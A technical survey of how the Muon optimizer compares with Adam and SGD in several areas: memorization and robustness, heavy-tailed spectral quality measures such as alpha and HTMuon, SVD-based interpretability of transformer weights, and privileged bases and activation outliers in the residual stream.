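An optimizer that learns rare facts quickly may also memorize rare errors. The gradient from a wrong birth date has the same form as one from a correct date, so if a model trained with Muon can learn a birth date that appears in a single training question, it can presumably learn a wrong one too. The biography task measures only how well a model recalls its training data, so it can't show whether Muon makes this problem worse.

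Li and colleagues studied label noise, replacing a fixed share of the answers with random ones. In their theory, Muon's loss falls quickly and then fluctuates slightly above the minimum, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. They also analysed power-law frequencies, with the number of frequency groups growing with the length of training. If the frequency of the i-th group is proportional to i^(−1.5) and the learning rate suits the length of the run, ten times as many steps can reduce Muon's excess loss about a hundredfold, while the lower bound for gradient descent falls only by a factor of about 2.2.

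However, both optimizers in this theory use the exact average gradient over all possible labels. That average always favours the correct answer, so training never includes an individual wrong label that the model could memorize. A better test would add a few wrong answers to the biography dataset and compare how often models trained with Muon and Adam repeat them.

### Robustness and transfer to new tasks

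If Muon learns a wider range of features, its models might cope better with damaged inputs and adapt more easily to new tasks. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested this on two image classifiers and two language models. They gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. They tested the image classifiers on images corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions, and also trained a new linear classifier on the frozen network to recognize car models. They tested the language models on text with added typing errors.

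| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.7 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on text with typing errors | 33.6 | not tested | 31.9 |

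Muon had the best average result in every test, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was small, and SGD was slightly better on blurred images. Muon also did best on three other image datasets, of satellite images, flowers and food. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on three sets of instructions. They used Adam for all the fine-tuning, but the models pretrained with Muon still reached lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam.

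These comparisons don't separate robustness from general quality, because the models had equal training budgets but not equal performance on clean data. For GPT-2, the difference on text with typing errors is about 0.05 in loss. Muon often leads by that much or more on clean text, so its features may not be especially resistant to errors. The earlier experiment with digits and pixels also showed that Muon can rely more than SGD on a feature that fails when the data change.

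Ruan and colleagues compare the optimizers at equal training loss in a theoretical model. All classes in the model are equally frequent, so it does not test the effect of rarity. Each input has one component shared by a group of similar classes, such as all dogs, and another that identifies its class, such as a particular breed. If these components have strengths a and b, and each group has n classes, the ratio of the signal that separates groups to the signal that separates classes within a group is √(1 + a²n/b²) under Muon and 1 + an/b under sign descent. With equal strengths and 100 breeds, the ratios are about 10 and 101. Muon gives fine distinctions more weight than sign descent does, which leads to a larger margin at the same loss. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest competitor.

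The theory also predicts that Muon gives the network's internal representations a higher effective rank. In GPT-2, the effective rank of the hidden states, computed from squared singular values and averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. The difference was much smaller in GPT-2 Medium, at 29.7 and 28.3. In ViT-S, the values were 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. But ViT-S did worse when trained with SGD than with Adam on corrupted images and on three of the four transfer tasks, so a higher effective rank doesn't by itself make features more robust or transferable.

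## Heavy-tail measures of model quality and their dependence on the optimizer

Stable rank and effective rank measure how even a weight spectrum is, but not whether an uneven one is better. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization holds that the large eigenvalues of WᵀW in a well-trained layer follow a power law, and that its exponent, alpha, indicates how well the layer has trained. Computing alpha requires the weights but no data. But Muon changes the weight spectrum, so an alpha that indicates a problem in a model trained with SGD or Adam may not indicate one in a model trained with Muon.

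### From random matrices to heavy tails

For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the theory starts from the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie between

s²(1 − √(M/N))² and s²(1 + √(M/N))².

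For a square matrix with s = 1, the range is 0 to 4.

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) compared this prediction with the weights of trained image networks. Small or old networks such as LeNet5 had a random-looking bulk and a few larger eigenvalues beyond its edge. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the bulk had no clear edge, and the eigenvalues thinned out roughly as a power law. They arranged these patterns into five phases of training, from random-like to heavy-tailed. They also produced a pathological sixth phase, in which one or a few eigenvalues dominate the matrix, by applying extreme regularization to the weights.

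A heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't require unusually large weights, because it can come from correlations among ordinary ones. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) note in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that trained matrices are strongly correlated, not truly random, and they use random matrix theory to describe them.

### How to fit alpha

The theory assumes that the density of the large eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−α) above some cutoff. Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates α for each layer as follows:

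1. Try a cutoff λ_min and keep the m eigenvalues above it.
2. Compute α = 1 + m / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), where the sum covers the eigenvalues kept.
3. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these eigenvalues and that of the fitted power law, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Repeat for other cutoffs and choose the one with the smallest distance.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying W by a constant doesn't change α, so uniform weight decay has no direct effect on it. *HTMuon* gives the conversion α = 1 + 1/(2s) when the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−s). The table uses this conversion to show what different values of α mean.

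| Alpha | 100th singular value divided by the largest | Contribution of each doubling of λ, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The last column concerns the sum of the eigenvalues. At α = 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 contribute as much to this sum as those between 2 and 4. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) uses this balance to explain why well-trained layers often have an α near 2. He treats an α above 2 as a sign that a layer has learned too little structure and an α below 2 as a sign of overfitting. The argument makes 2 a natural boundary, but it doesn't prove that training converges there.

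The table also shows that alpha measures how even the large singular values are. Alpha grows without limit as they become equal. An optimizer that makes them more even will therefore raise alpha, whether or not it makes the model worse.

### Where the fit is fragile

The cutoff can change alpha a great deal. In a large square random matrix with s = 1, a cutoff of 1 keeps 39% of the eigenvalues and gives an alpha of 2.5, while a cutoff of 2.25 keeps 14% and gives an alpha of 5.0. Both fits are poor. Under the fitted power laws, 12% and 10% of the kept eigenvalues, respectively, would lie above 4, where the matrix has almost none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can reveal such a poor fit, which can't be detected from alpha alone.

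Small matrices have few eigenvalues to fit, so estimates of α are less precise. With m eigenvalues in the fit, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√m, which is 0.32 for α = 2 and m = 10. Choosing the cutoff from the same data adds uncertainty.

Isolated outliers cause a different problem, because they can make the stable rank small without producing a heavy tail. The worked matrix from the first section, with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.03, has a stable rank of only 1.9, but fitting its whole spectrum gives an alpha of about 144. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) leaves out alphas of 8 or more when averaging over layers, because they indicate a poor fit or a random-like matrix. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) instead treats values above 6 as random-like.

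Outliers can also make alpha misleadingly low. To detect them, Martin shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys their learned arrangement, and looks for eigenvalues that still exceed the range expected for a random matrix. He calls these "correlation traps". In a very long training run on MNIST digits, test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell sharply. Traps appeared as the fall began, but the average alpha of the first two layers dropped below 2 only later. Martin attributes the delay to the traps distorting the fit.

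### Evidence that alpha tracks quality, and what else shifts it

The early evidence came from Martin and Mahoney, who reduced the batch size from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet. The spectra of its fully connected layers moved from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. This result fits the theory but also shows that a training setting can change the spectrum. For a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500, so the weights have more opportunity to move away from their random starting values.

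Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, studied how step size and batch size can create heavy tails. For SGD on a linear regression with one weight w, each update has the form

wₖ₊₁ = aₖwₖ + bₖ,

where aₖ is 1 minus the step size times the batch average of the squared input. If the size of aₖ sometimes exceeds 1 but the weight shrinks on average, occasional runs of growth give w a power-law distribution. The step size, the batch size and the spread of the data all affect its exponent.

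This theory describes how weights vary over a long run, not the eigenvalues of a single matrix, so it supports alpha's dependence on these settings only by analogy. The mechanism also can't work the same way under Muon, whose steps don't grow with the weights. With weight decay, no singular value can stay above 1/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient, so the weights can't follow a power law without an upper limit.

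Comparing different kinds of models can reverse the relation between alpha and quality. Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 image classifiers from a public contest on predicting test accuracy. They grouped the models by depth, so that only settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay varied within a group. Better models had a lower alpha within each group, but in one of the contest's two tasks this trend reversed when the groups were pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox.

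A change of architecture can also break the link between alpha and model quality. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* compares ordinary language models with versions that replace layer normalization with a bounded function. In the largest models, trained on 118 million tokens, the replacement raised the share of layers with an alpha below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2%, but it also made validation loss 27.9% worse.

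### HTMuon's attempt to restore heavy tails

*HTMuon* starts from the claim that Muon's flat updates suppress heavy tails in the weights and so limit model quality. Its optimizer belongs to the power family described earlier, usually with p = 0.125. For the worked matrix, this exponent reduces the ratio of the largest singular value to the others from 33 to 1.55, about as far as Muon's five Newton–Schulz steps do.

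The singular value spectra of HTMuon's updates are still quite flat. If the momentum had an alpha of 2, the update would have an alpha of 9, above the limit of 8 that Martin and Mahoney used for weights. HTMuon also retains some of the gradient's overall size. If all the momentum's singular values fall by a factor of ten, its update shrinks by 25%, while Muon's stays the same.

The table gives validation perplexities from *HTMuon*. The LLaMA models were trained on C4 and GPT-2 on OpenWebText. The largest model was trained with the new rule on every fifth step and Muon on the others to save time.

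| Model | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 60 million parameters | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| LLaMA, 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| LLaMA, 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT-2 small | 25.19 | 22.46 | 22.20 |

Alpha was also lower under HTMuon than under Muon in most layers of the LLaMA and ResNet models examined. In another comparison, COSMOS, a hybrid optimizer that orthogonalizes only part of the momentum, gave a lower average alpha than Muon and slightly lower perplexities (28.62 and 22.15 in the two smallest models).

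Learning-rate tuning may explain part of HTMuon's advantage. In the LLaMA models with 60 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters, Muon did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower rate might have improved its results. At 350 million parameters, Muon's best rate was inside the search range, and HTMuon's advantage was only 0.02. The experiments also used Muon for the embedding and output layers, which developers usually train with AdamW.

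One ablation separates the effect of the update spectrum's shape from the effect of the information in the momentum's singular values. It replaces the i-th singular value with i^(−0.25) at every step, which gives the update an alpha of 3. Perplexity was 28.52 for the smallest model and 21.65 for the next size up, between the results for Muon and HTMuon. A fixed uneven spectrum therefore helped, but less than one based on the momentum. Making the spectrum more uneven can also give worse results than Muon. On GPT-2, this happened when raising p from 0.125 to 0.25 increased perplexity from 22.20 to 22.83.

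These experiments show that a less even update can lower both perplexity and alpha, but not that the lower alpha caused the improvement. HTMuon also gives less weight to directions that may be mostly noise, which could reduce the loss whatever happens to the weight spectrum.

### AdamW and Muon on MNIST

Martin compared AdamW and Muon on a network with three fully connected layers, trained to classify MNIST digits. He trained the network for 20 epochs with each optimizer, and also for 500 epochs with Muon.

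| Layer | Alpha, AdamW, 20 epochs | Alpha, Muon, 20 epochs | Alpha, Muon, 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Below 2 | About 4 | Approaching 2 |
| Second | Approaching 2 | About 4 | Approaching 2 |
| Third | Approaching 2 | Approaching 2 | Approaching 2 |

Muon reached high training and test accuracy sooner, but the two optimizers had similar accuracy after 20 epochs. In the long Muon run, alpha in the first two layers fluctuated between 3 and 6 before slowly approaching 2. Training and test accuracy rose slowly throughout.

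Martin interprets AdamW's low alpha in the first layer as a sign of overfitting, and Muon's path as a slow approach to the best state. But AdamW's accuracy kept improving while alpha was below 2. Muon's accuracy was already comparable after 20 epochs, when alpha in two layers was about twice the supposed optimum.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Martin didn't tune the learning rates. For the first layer, he used the standard fit for AdamW, but for Muon he used clip_xmax, an option that trims the largest eigenvalues. Removing large eigenvalues raises alpha if the cutoff stays fixed, but the cutoff may also change, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The difference in the second layer doesn't have this problem. The third layer has only ten outputs, one for each digit, so its alpha is imprecise.

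In a separate experiment with plain SGD, Martin trained a similar network at six learning rates, with five seeds per rate. At the highest rate, 0.32, the first layer's alpha averaged 2.00. Only three of the 60 fits for the first two layers gave an alpha below 2, so the low alpha under AdamW is not typical of this kind of network.

He also tested an optimizer that pushes alpha toward 2. His method, WW-PGD, adjusts the large singular values of the weights after each epoch of AdamW training. Over five runs of 35 epochs each, alpha moved closer to 2 in every layer, but test accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. This suggests that the first layer's low alpha had not been harming the network. In preliminary experiments, however, WW-PGD restored the test accuracy of a badly overfitted network, so it may help when a network really is overfitted.

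### Defect or optimizer effect?

Muon's weaker tails may be a real defect. HTMuon supports this view, since it lowered both alpha and perplexity relative to Muon. Alternatively, alpha may reflect the optimizer as well as the quality of the model, so thresholds from SGD or Adam models may not apply to Muon. The MNIST results favour this second view, because models with similar accuracy had very different values of alpha.

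Language models give another reason for doubt. Muon usually gives flatter weight spectra than AdamW by entropy and stable rank, but it also gives lower perplexity in every row of the HTMuon table. If AdamW also gives a lower alpha than Muon, alpha ranks the two optimizers in the wrong order. *HTMuon* compares alpha only between Muon and its variants, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

A better test would be to train the same architecture with SGD, AdamW and Muon, each at several learning rates and batch sizes, and fit alpha the same way throughout. The first comparison would be within each optimizer, to check whether a lower alpha predicts a better model, and the second would be between models from different optimizers at the same validation loss. If alpha still differed between those models, each optimizer would need its own thresholds. Because their losses would match, the second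 comparison would also need another measure of quality, such as accuracy on new tasks. If a lower alpha predicted better results on that measure both within and between optimizers, the case for a real defect would be much stronger.

Neither HTMuon nor Martin's MNIST experiment includes such a test. The contest models come closest. Alpha worked as a measure of quality within groups of models of equal depth but failed when the groups were pooled, which is why both steps are necessary. Pooling models trained with different optimizers could cause the same failure.

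An overall shift in alpha would matter less to methods that only compare layers within one model, such as those that use alpha to set each layer's learning rate. But the MNIST results suggest that the optimizer can also change how the layers rank by alpha. The first layer had the lowest alpha under AdamW, while the third had the lowest after 20 epochs with Muon.

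## Reading the top singular directions of transformers trained with Muon

Alpha and the rank measures use only the singular values of a weight matrix. Other interpretability methods use its singular directions to find out which inputs a layer responds to and what it outputs. Researchers developed these methods on models such as GPT-2, before developers adopted Muon. If Muon's flatter weight spectra mix the learned directions together, the methods would still return directions, but those directions could mean little.

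### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) proposed a way to read weights without running the model. It starts from a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the running hidden vector to which each transformer block adds its output. For an attention head, the product of the value and output matrices is such a matrix. The method then has three steps:

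1. Compute the SVD of the matrix.
2. Multiply an output direction uᵢ by the unembedding matrix, which turns a residual-stream vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.
3. List the tokens with the highest scores and judge whether they share a meaning.

The sign of a singular pair is arbitrary, so −uᵢ gives a second list. The same method works for input directions and for the directions in which an MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream.

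Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, in which each head's value-output matrix is 1,024 × 1,024 but has at most 64 nonzero singular values. In many heads and MLP matrices, the top tokens of a singular direction formed a recognizable group. When they deleted individual directions from the weights, the scores of tokens in the matching group changed much more than those of unrelated tokens.

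The deletions are better evidence than the token lists. People readily see a theme in twenty words, and related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so even a random direction can produce a list that looks coherent. Interpreting a middle-layer direction from its list also requires assuming that the direction means the same thing there as it does at the output.

A direction with a large singular value isn't necessarily easy to interpret either. Brown applied the SVD to image networks and also found the top singular direction systematically less interpretable than the others. In the image classifier VGG-16, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture that many classes share.

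Later work added causal measurements. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat each singular pair of an MLP matrix as a detector of an input pattern linked to an effect on the output, and measure how much each pair contributes directly to the model's predictions. They tested the method on the GPT-2 family. It is orders of magnitude faster than training a separate interpretable model.

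*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the output vocabulary matrix. In GPT-OSS-120B the singular directions form a graded hierarchy of token groups, while in Gemma-2-2B old English spellings dominate. The models differ in their training data and vocabularies, so the optimizer may not have caused the difference. Developers usually train the output layer with AdamW even when they train the hidden layers with Muon, so switching to Muon should affect the output matrix's singular directions less than those of the hidden layers.

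### Ranking, outliers and the identity of directions

A flatter weight spectrum could harm these methods in several ways. The mildest is that ranking directions by singular value would become less useful. If the largest singular values are 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, their order is almost no help in deciding which direction matters most, and a method that examines only the top ten will miss many that are about as strong.

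Some methods treat singular values that stand above the bulk as learned structure. Training could raise the bulk or lower these outliers, and the methods would then find less structure even if the layer had learned just as much.

The most serious problem is that the SVD doesn't uniquely determine singular vectors whose singular values are equal. Suppose a matrix writes place names along one direction and months along another, with equal singular values. The SVD could return these two directions, or it could return their sum and difference. The top tokens of the sum would be a mixture of places and months. The difference would have places at one end and months at the other, which would look like a meaningful contrast that the model doesn't actually have.

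These problems can occur separately. The example matrix in the first section has one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.03. Its top direction is identifiable, but the other 999 are arbitrary. Muon-trained weights may be similar, because a few large singular values still dominate the stable rank in Moonlight and Kimi K2.

### How far a small change can turn a singular vector

Exactly equal singular values are rare, so the practical question is how close they can be before the directions become unreliable. Per-Åke Wedin answered it in 1972 with a bound on how far a change E in a matrix can turn its singular vectors. For the top direction, one form of the bound is

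sin θ ≤ ‖E‖₂ / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖E‖₂),

where θ is the angle between the old and new directions. The bound applies only if the gap σ₁ − σ₂ is larger than ‖E‖₂.

If a change has a spectral norm of 0.01 and the top two singular values are 1.0 and 0.9, the bound is 0.01/0.09 = 0.11, so the top direction turns by at most about 6 degrees. If the values are 1.0 and 0.99, the gap equals the norm of the change, and the bound doesn't limit how far the direction turns. A change of this size could lower the first value to 0.99 and raise the second to 1.0, which would swap the two directions.

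The plane that contains both directions can still be stable. If the third singular value is 0.5, the gap below the pair is 0.49, and the same kind of bound limits the plane's rotation to 0.01/0.48, or 1.2 degrees. When several singular values are nearly equal, we can therefore interpret the subspace their directions span, even if the individual directions mean nothing.

Wedin's bound describes the worst case, and random changes usually turn singular directions by less. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has singular values evenly spaced between 0 and 2, so that neighbours differ by 0.002. If we add a random Gaussian matrix with a spectral norm of 0.01, five times the gap, the bound gives no useful limit. To first order, though, a typical direction turns by only about 6 degrees, because the change spreads over a million pairings of directions, few of which involve close neighbours.

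Muon's steps are larger. A random orthogonal step with a learning rate of 0.02 would turn a typical direction in that matrix by more than 20 degrees. The bulk directions of a Muon-trained matrix could therefore keep changing until the learning rate falls near the end of training, which would make a reading from an intermediate checkpoint especially unreliable.

Readers raised the gap problem soon after Millidge and Black published their post. How far a small change to a matrix rotates its singular directions depends on the absolute gaps between neighbouring singular values. In the attention heads Millidge and Black studied, the values fell roughly exponentially, so neighbours were reasonably well separated on a logarithmic scale, but the absolute gaps shrank with the values. If 64 values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, the gap between neighbours is 0.44 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom.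 The same small change then rotates the bottom directions about 16 times as far as the top ones, so the weaker directions are less reliable even without Muon.

Some evidence suggests that Muon creates this problem, at least in simple tasks. In a matrix-fitting experiment by Parviz and colleagues, Muon recovered the true singular directions later and less cleanly than AdamW did.

### Outliers above the random-matrix edge

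Random matrix theory offers a way to decide which singular values of a weight matrix are outliers. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of language models' weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In these models, some types of matrix depart strongly from the law while others stay close to their initial state, and the pattern is similar across blocks and models.

Both the smallest and the largest singular values differ from the random prediction. Wherever they differ, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the layer's activations, so the differences seem to reflect the data. A method that reads only the top directions would miss what the layer has learned at the lower end of the spectrum.

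The singular direction of an outlier is only an estimate of the learned direction. Suppose a large square matrix is the sum of a learned rank-one matrix with singular value s and Gaussian noise whose singular values range from 0 to 2. According to random matrix theory, when s is greater than 1, the top singular value of the sum is s + 1/s, and the angle θ between its top singular direction and the learned one satisfies sin θ = 1/s.

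| Strength of the learned pair | Top singular value | Angle from the learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2 (no outlier) | About 90° |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 65° |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 42° |
| 3 | 3.33 | 19° |
| 10 | 10.1 | 6° |

Whether a learned pair produces an outlier, and how accurate its direction is, depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. If an optimizer doubles the noise so that the edge rises from 2 to 4, a learned pair of strength 3 still produces an outlier, but the outlier's direction is 42 degrees off instead of 19. Once the edge exceeds 6, the outlier disappears. Muon adds noise in nearly every direction, but a persistent direction can still grow far above that noise. In the earlier example with weight decay, the top singular direction would lie within 2 degrees of the persistent one.

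A layer trained with Muon can match the random law, and so look untrained, even though every entry has changed. In a model trained with little weight decay, a random-looking bulk may consist mostly of the initial weights. In the Muon run by Dolatabadi and colleagues, weight decay had removed nearly all of the initial weights, so any random-looking bulk must have come from training.

The opposite error is also possible if Muon raises many small singular values together. The lower end of the spectrum will then depart from the random law, and some of that departure may reflect the optimizer more than the data. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular vectors with the activations, which is a useful check because a change in the singular values alone wouldn't make the two overlap.

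### Activation weighting and sparse parts

A flat weight spectrum would do less harm if singular values were a poor guide to importance anyway. The contribution of a singular pair to a layer's output depends on the inputs as well as on the weights. Its average squared size is

σᵢ² × average of (vᵢᵀx)².

Suppose one pair of singular vectors has a singular value of 1, and the inputs have an average squared component of 0.01 along its input direction. A second pair has a singular value of 0.1 and an average squared component of 4. The first pair contributes 0.01 to the average squared output and the second contributes 0.04, so the pair with the smaller singular value contributes four times as much.

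This suggests taking the SVD of WC^(1/2), where C is the average of xxᵀ over real inputs. Its singular values measure the size of the output on those inputs. They can be well separated even if W's singular values are all equal, because the activations of language models usually have low stable rank. But if W is orthogonal, the input directions of WC^(1/2) are the main directions of the activations. The weighting makes the directions identifiable again, but W determines only which output direction each one maps to.

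Another option is to weight directions by their effect on a task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the spectra of task gradients to find the attention heads and MLPs that GPT-2 small relies on. It then tests these components by restricting the residual stream to their subspace. For components shared across 12 tasks, this restriction raised the score difference in favour of the target token on every task, by 0.86 to 4.51. The method still uses an SVD, so small gaps between singular values could affect it, but the relevant gaps are no longer those of the weights alone.

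Sparse methods avoid the gap problem in a different way. If two features have equal strength and each appears in 1% of inputs, rarely together, the activations vary equally along both directions, so an SVD can't separate them. But almost every nonzero activation lies on one of two lines, which a sparse method can find. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Transcoders approximate the output of a whole MLP layer with a few active features.

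Sparse methods can also find more features than the layer has dimensions, which matters if facts overlap in superposition. An SVD always returns perpendicular directions and can't return more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

However, sparse dictionaries have stability problems too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A dictionary can also split one feature of the network into several. The paper argues that a clear verbal description of a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it, and that stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

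In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features active in late layers closely matched individual MLP neurons. The table shows how many features recurred when they retrained a transcoder from a different random seed.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a strong match in the other run | Of these, features that match a neuron |
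|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About 30% of the features recurred in the smallest transcoder and about 2% in the largest. Features that match neurons made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest and about half in the largest.

Neurons may therefore be a better unit of analysis for Muon-trained models than singular directions. A neuron is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, and the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so neurons remain well defined no matter how flat the weight spectrum is. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction, the resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did. But transcoders were much better at isolating specific two-word phrases. They had a feature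 that responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

### What researchers have measured in Muon-trained models

There is very little direct evidence on whether these methods work differently on models trained with Muon. Vocabulary readings, sparse-autoencoder studies and circuit analyses of Moonlight or Kimi K2 are hard to find, if any exist, and so are comparisons between small models trained with Muon and those trained with Adam. Most of the available measurements are of activations or overall behaviour.

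Ruan and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states, and its margin was larger under Muon than under Adam or SGD at nearly every layer. The correct class was therefore easier to read from the activations with a linear probe. But a probe's direction is fitted to labelled examples, whereas an SVD of the weights uses no labels and may not find the same direction.

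The optimizer may change how a network divides work among its attention heads. In small attention models, Dragutinović and colleagues found that the heads learned one after another with gradient descent but at the same time with orthogonalized updates, which may also have placed related concepts in separate heads. If this also happens in language models, a circuit found in an Adam-trained model might be spread over different heads in a Muon-trained one.

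*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines attention sinks, in which a head directs most of its attention to the first token and so has little effect. It compares a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and two changes to the architecture against a model trained with Adam. Sinks appeared in both. In the Adam model, the affected heads had very large query and key values in a few coordinates and gave most other tokens negative scores. In the Muon model, the large values were spread over many coordinates and the scores were more balanced. The changes to the architecture may have caused part of the difference.

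### Rotations of the residual stream

The attention-sink result concerns individual coordinates, where Muon and Adam clearly differ in theory. Suppose we rotate the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix R, replacing every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ and every matrix W that writes to it with RW. The network still computes the same function, apart from some details of the normalization layers. The residual stream's coordinates therefore have no special meaning unless training gives them one, in which case the residual stream has a privileged basis.

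Muon treats all such rotations alike. If a matrix changes from W to RW, its gradient and momentum change from G to RG and from M to RM. With M = UΣVᵀ, exact orthogonalization of RM gives

RUVᵀ,

which is the old update rotated in the same way. The Newton–Schulz iteration preserves this property because

(RX)(RX)ᵀ(RX) = R(XXᵀX),

and the quintic term behaves similarly. *Muon-C* (2026) proves that such transformations of the rows and columns leave Muon's direction unchanged once we undo them. Weight decay also commutes with R, and Gaussian initialization favours no direction. A rotated network therefore follows a rotated version of the same training path.

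Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling lacks this property. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains that squaring the gradient's entries removes information about how they vary together, and that Adam would need this information to rotate its second running average correctly.

Muon has a narrower symmetry than SGD. Maes and colleagues call an optimizer rotation equivariant if rotating the whole list of parameters rotates its training path in the same way. SGD is rotation equivariant, but Muon isn't, because a general rotation of the list would mix entries from different rows, columns and layers and so change the singular values. Muon commutes only with rotations of a matrix's inputs or outputs, which is enough to cover rotations of the residual stream.

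Reading singular vectors as tokens through the unembedding matrix works without a privileged basis, because rotating the residual stream rotates both the vectors and the matrix and leaves every token's score unchanged. Removing the privileged basis would mainly affect methods that examine single coordinates of the residual stream.

### Why suspicion fell on Adam

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why some coordinates have unusually large values. Tim Dettmers had found that large transformers have coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded an absolute value of 6 on some token.

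Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like samples from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single coordinate 20 times the typical size would raise the kurtosis of a vector of width 1,280 to about 74. The kurtosis they measured was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

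They then tested possible causes. Layer normalization treats coordinates separately, so they replaced it with a version that has one learned scale for the whole vector, but the large coordinates remained. Rounding errors might also have favoured certain coordinates, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

Finally, they trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the large values appeared in the coordinates that the layers used, and the residual stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3. When every connection had its own rotation, the effect almost vanished. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so the privileged basis wasn't necessary for good performance. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the privileged basis, since it was the strongest remaining operation that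 depends on the coordinates, but they didn't consider this proven.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They reproduced the large coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories, and the privileged basis disappeared when they replaced Adam with SGD. This is good evidence that Adam caused the privileged basis in that model, though the model was very small.

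### Activation outliers remain when only the optimizer changes

Muon should also remove the privileged basis, but only if nothing else in training favours particular coordinates. In practice, AdamW still trains some parts of the network, and each normalization gain can privilege its own coordinate under any optimizer.

Park and colleagues designed their training recipe to address this problem. They used Muon for the hidden matrices, gave each normalization layer a single scale, and placed one learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer. The two learned matrices spread large embedding values over many coordinates, and developers can merge them into the neighbouring layers after training. The table shows the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) in 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

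| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 |

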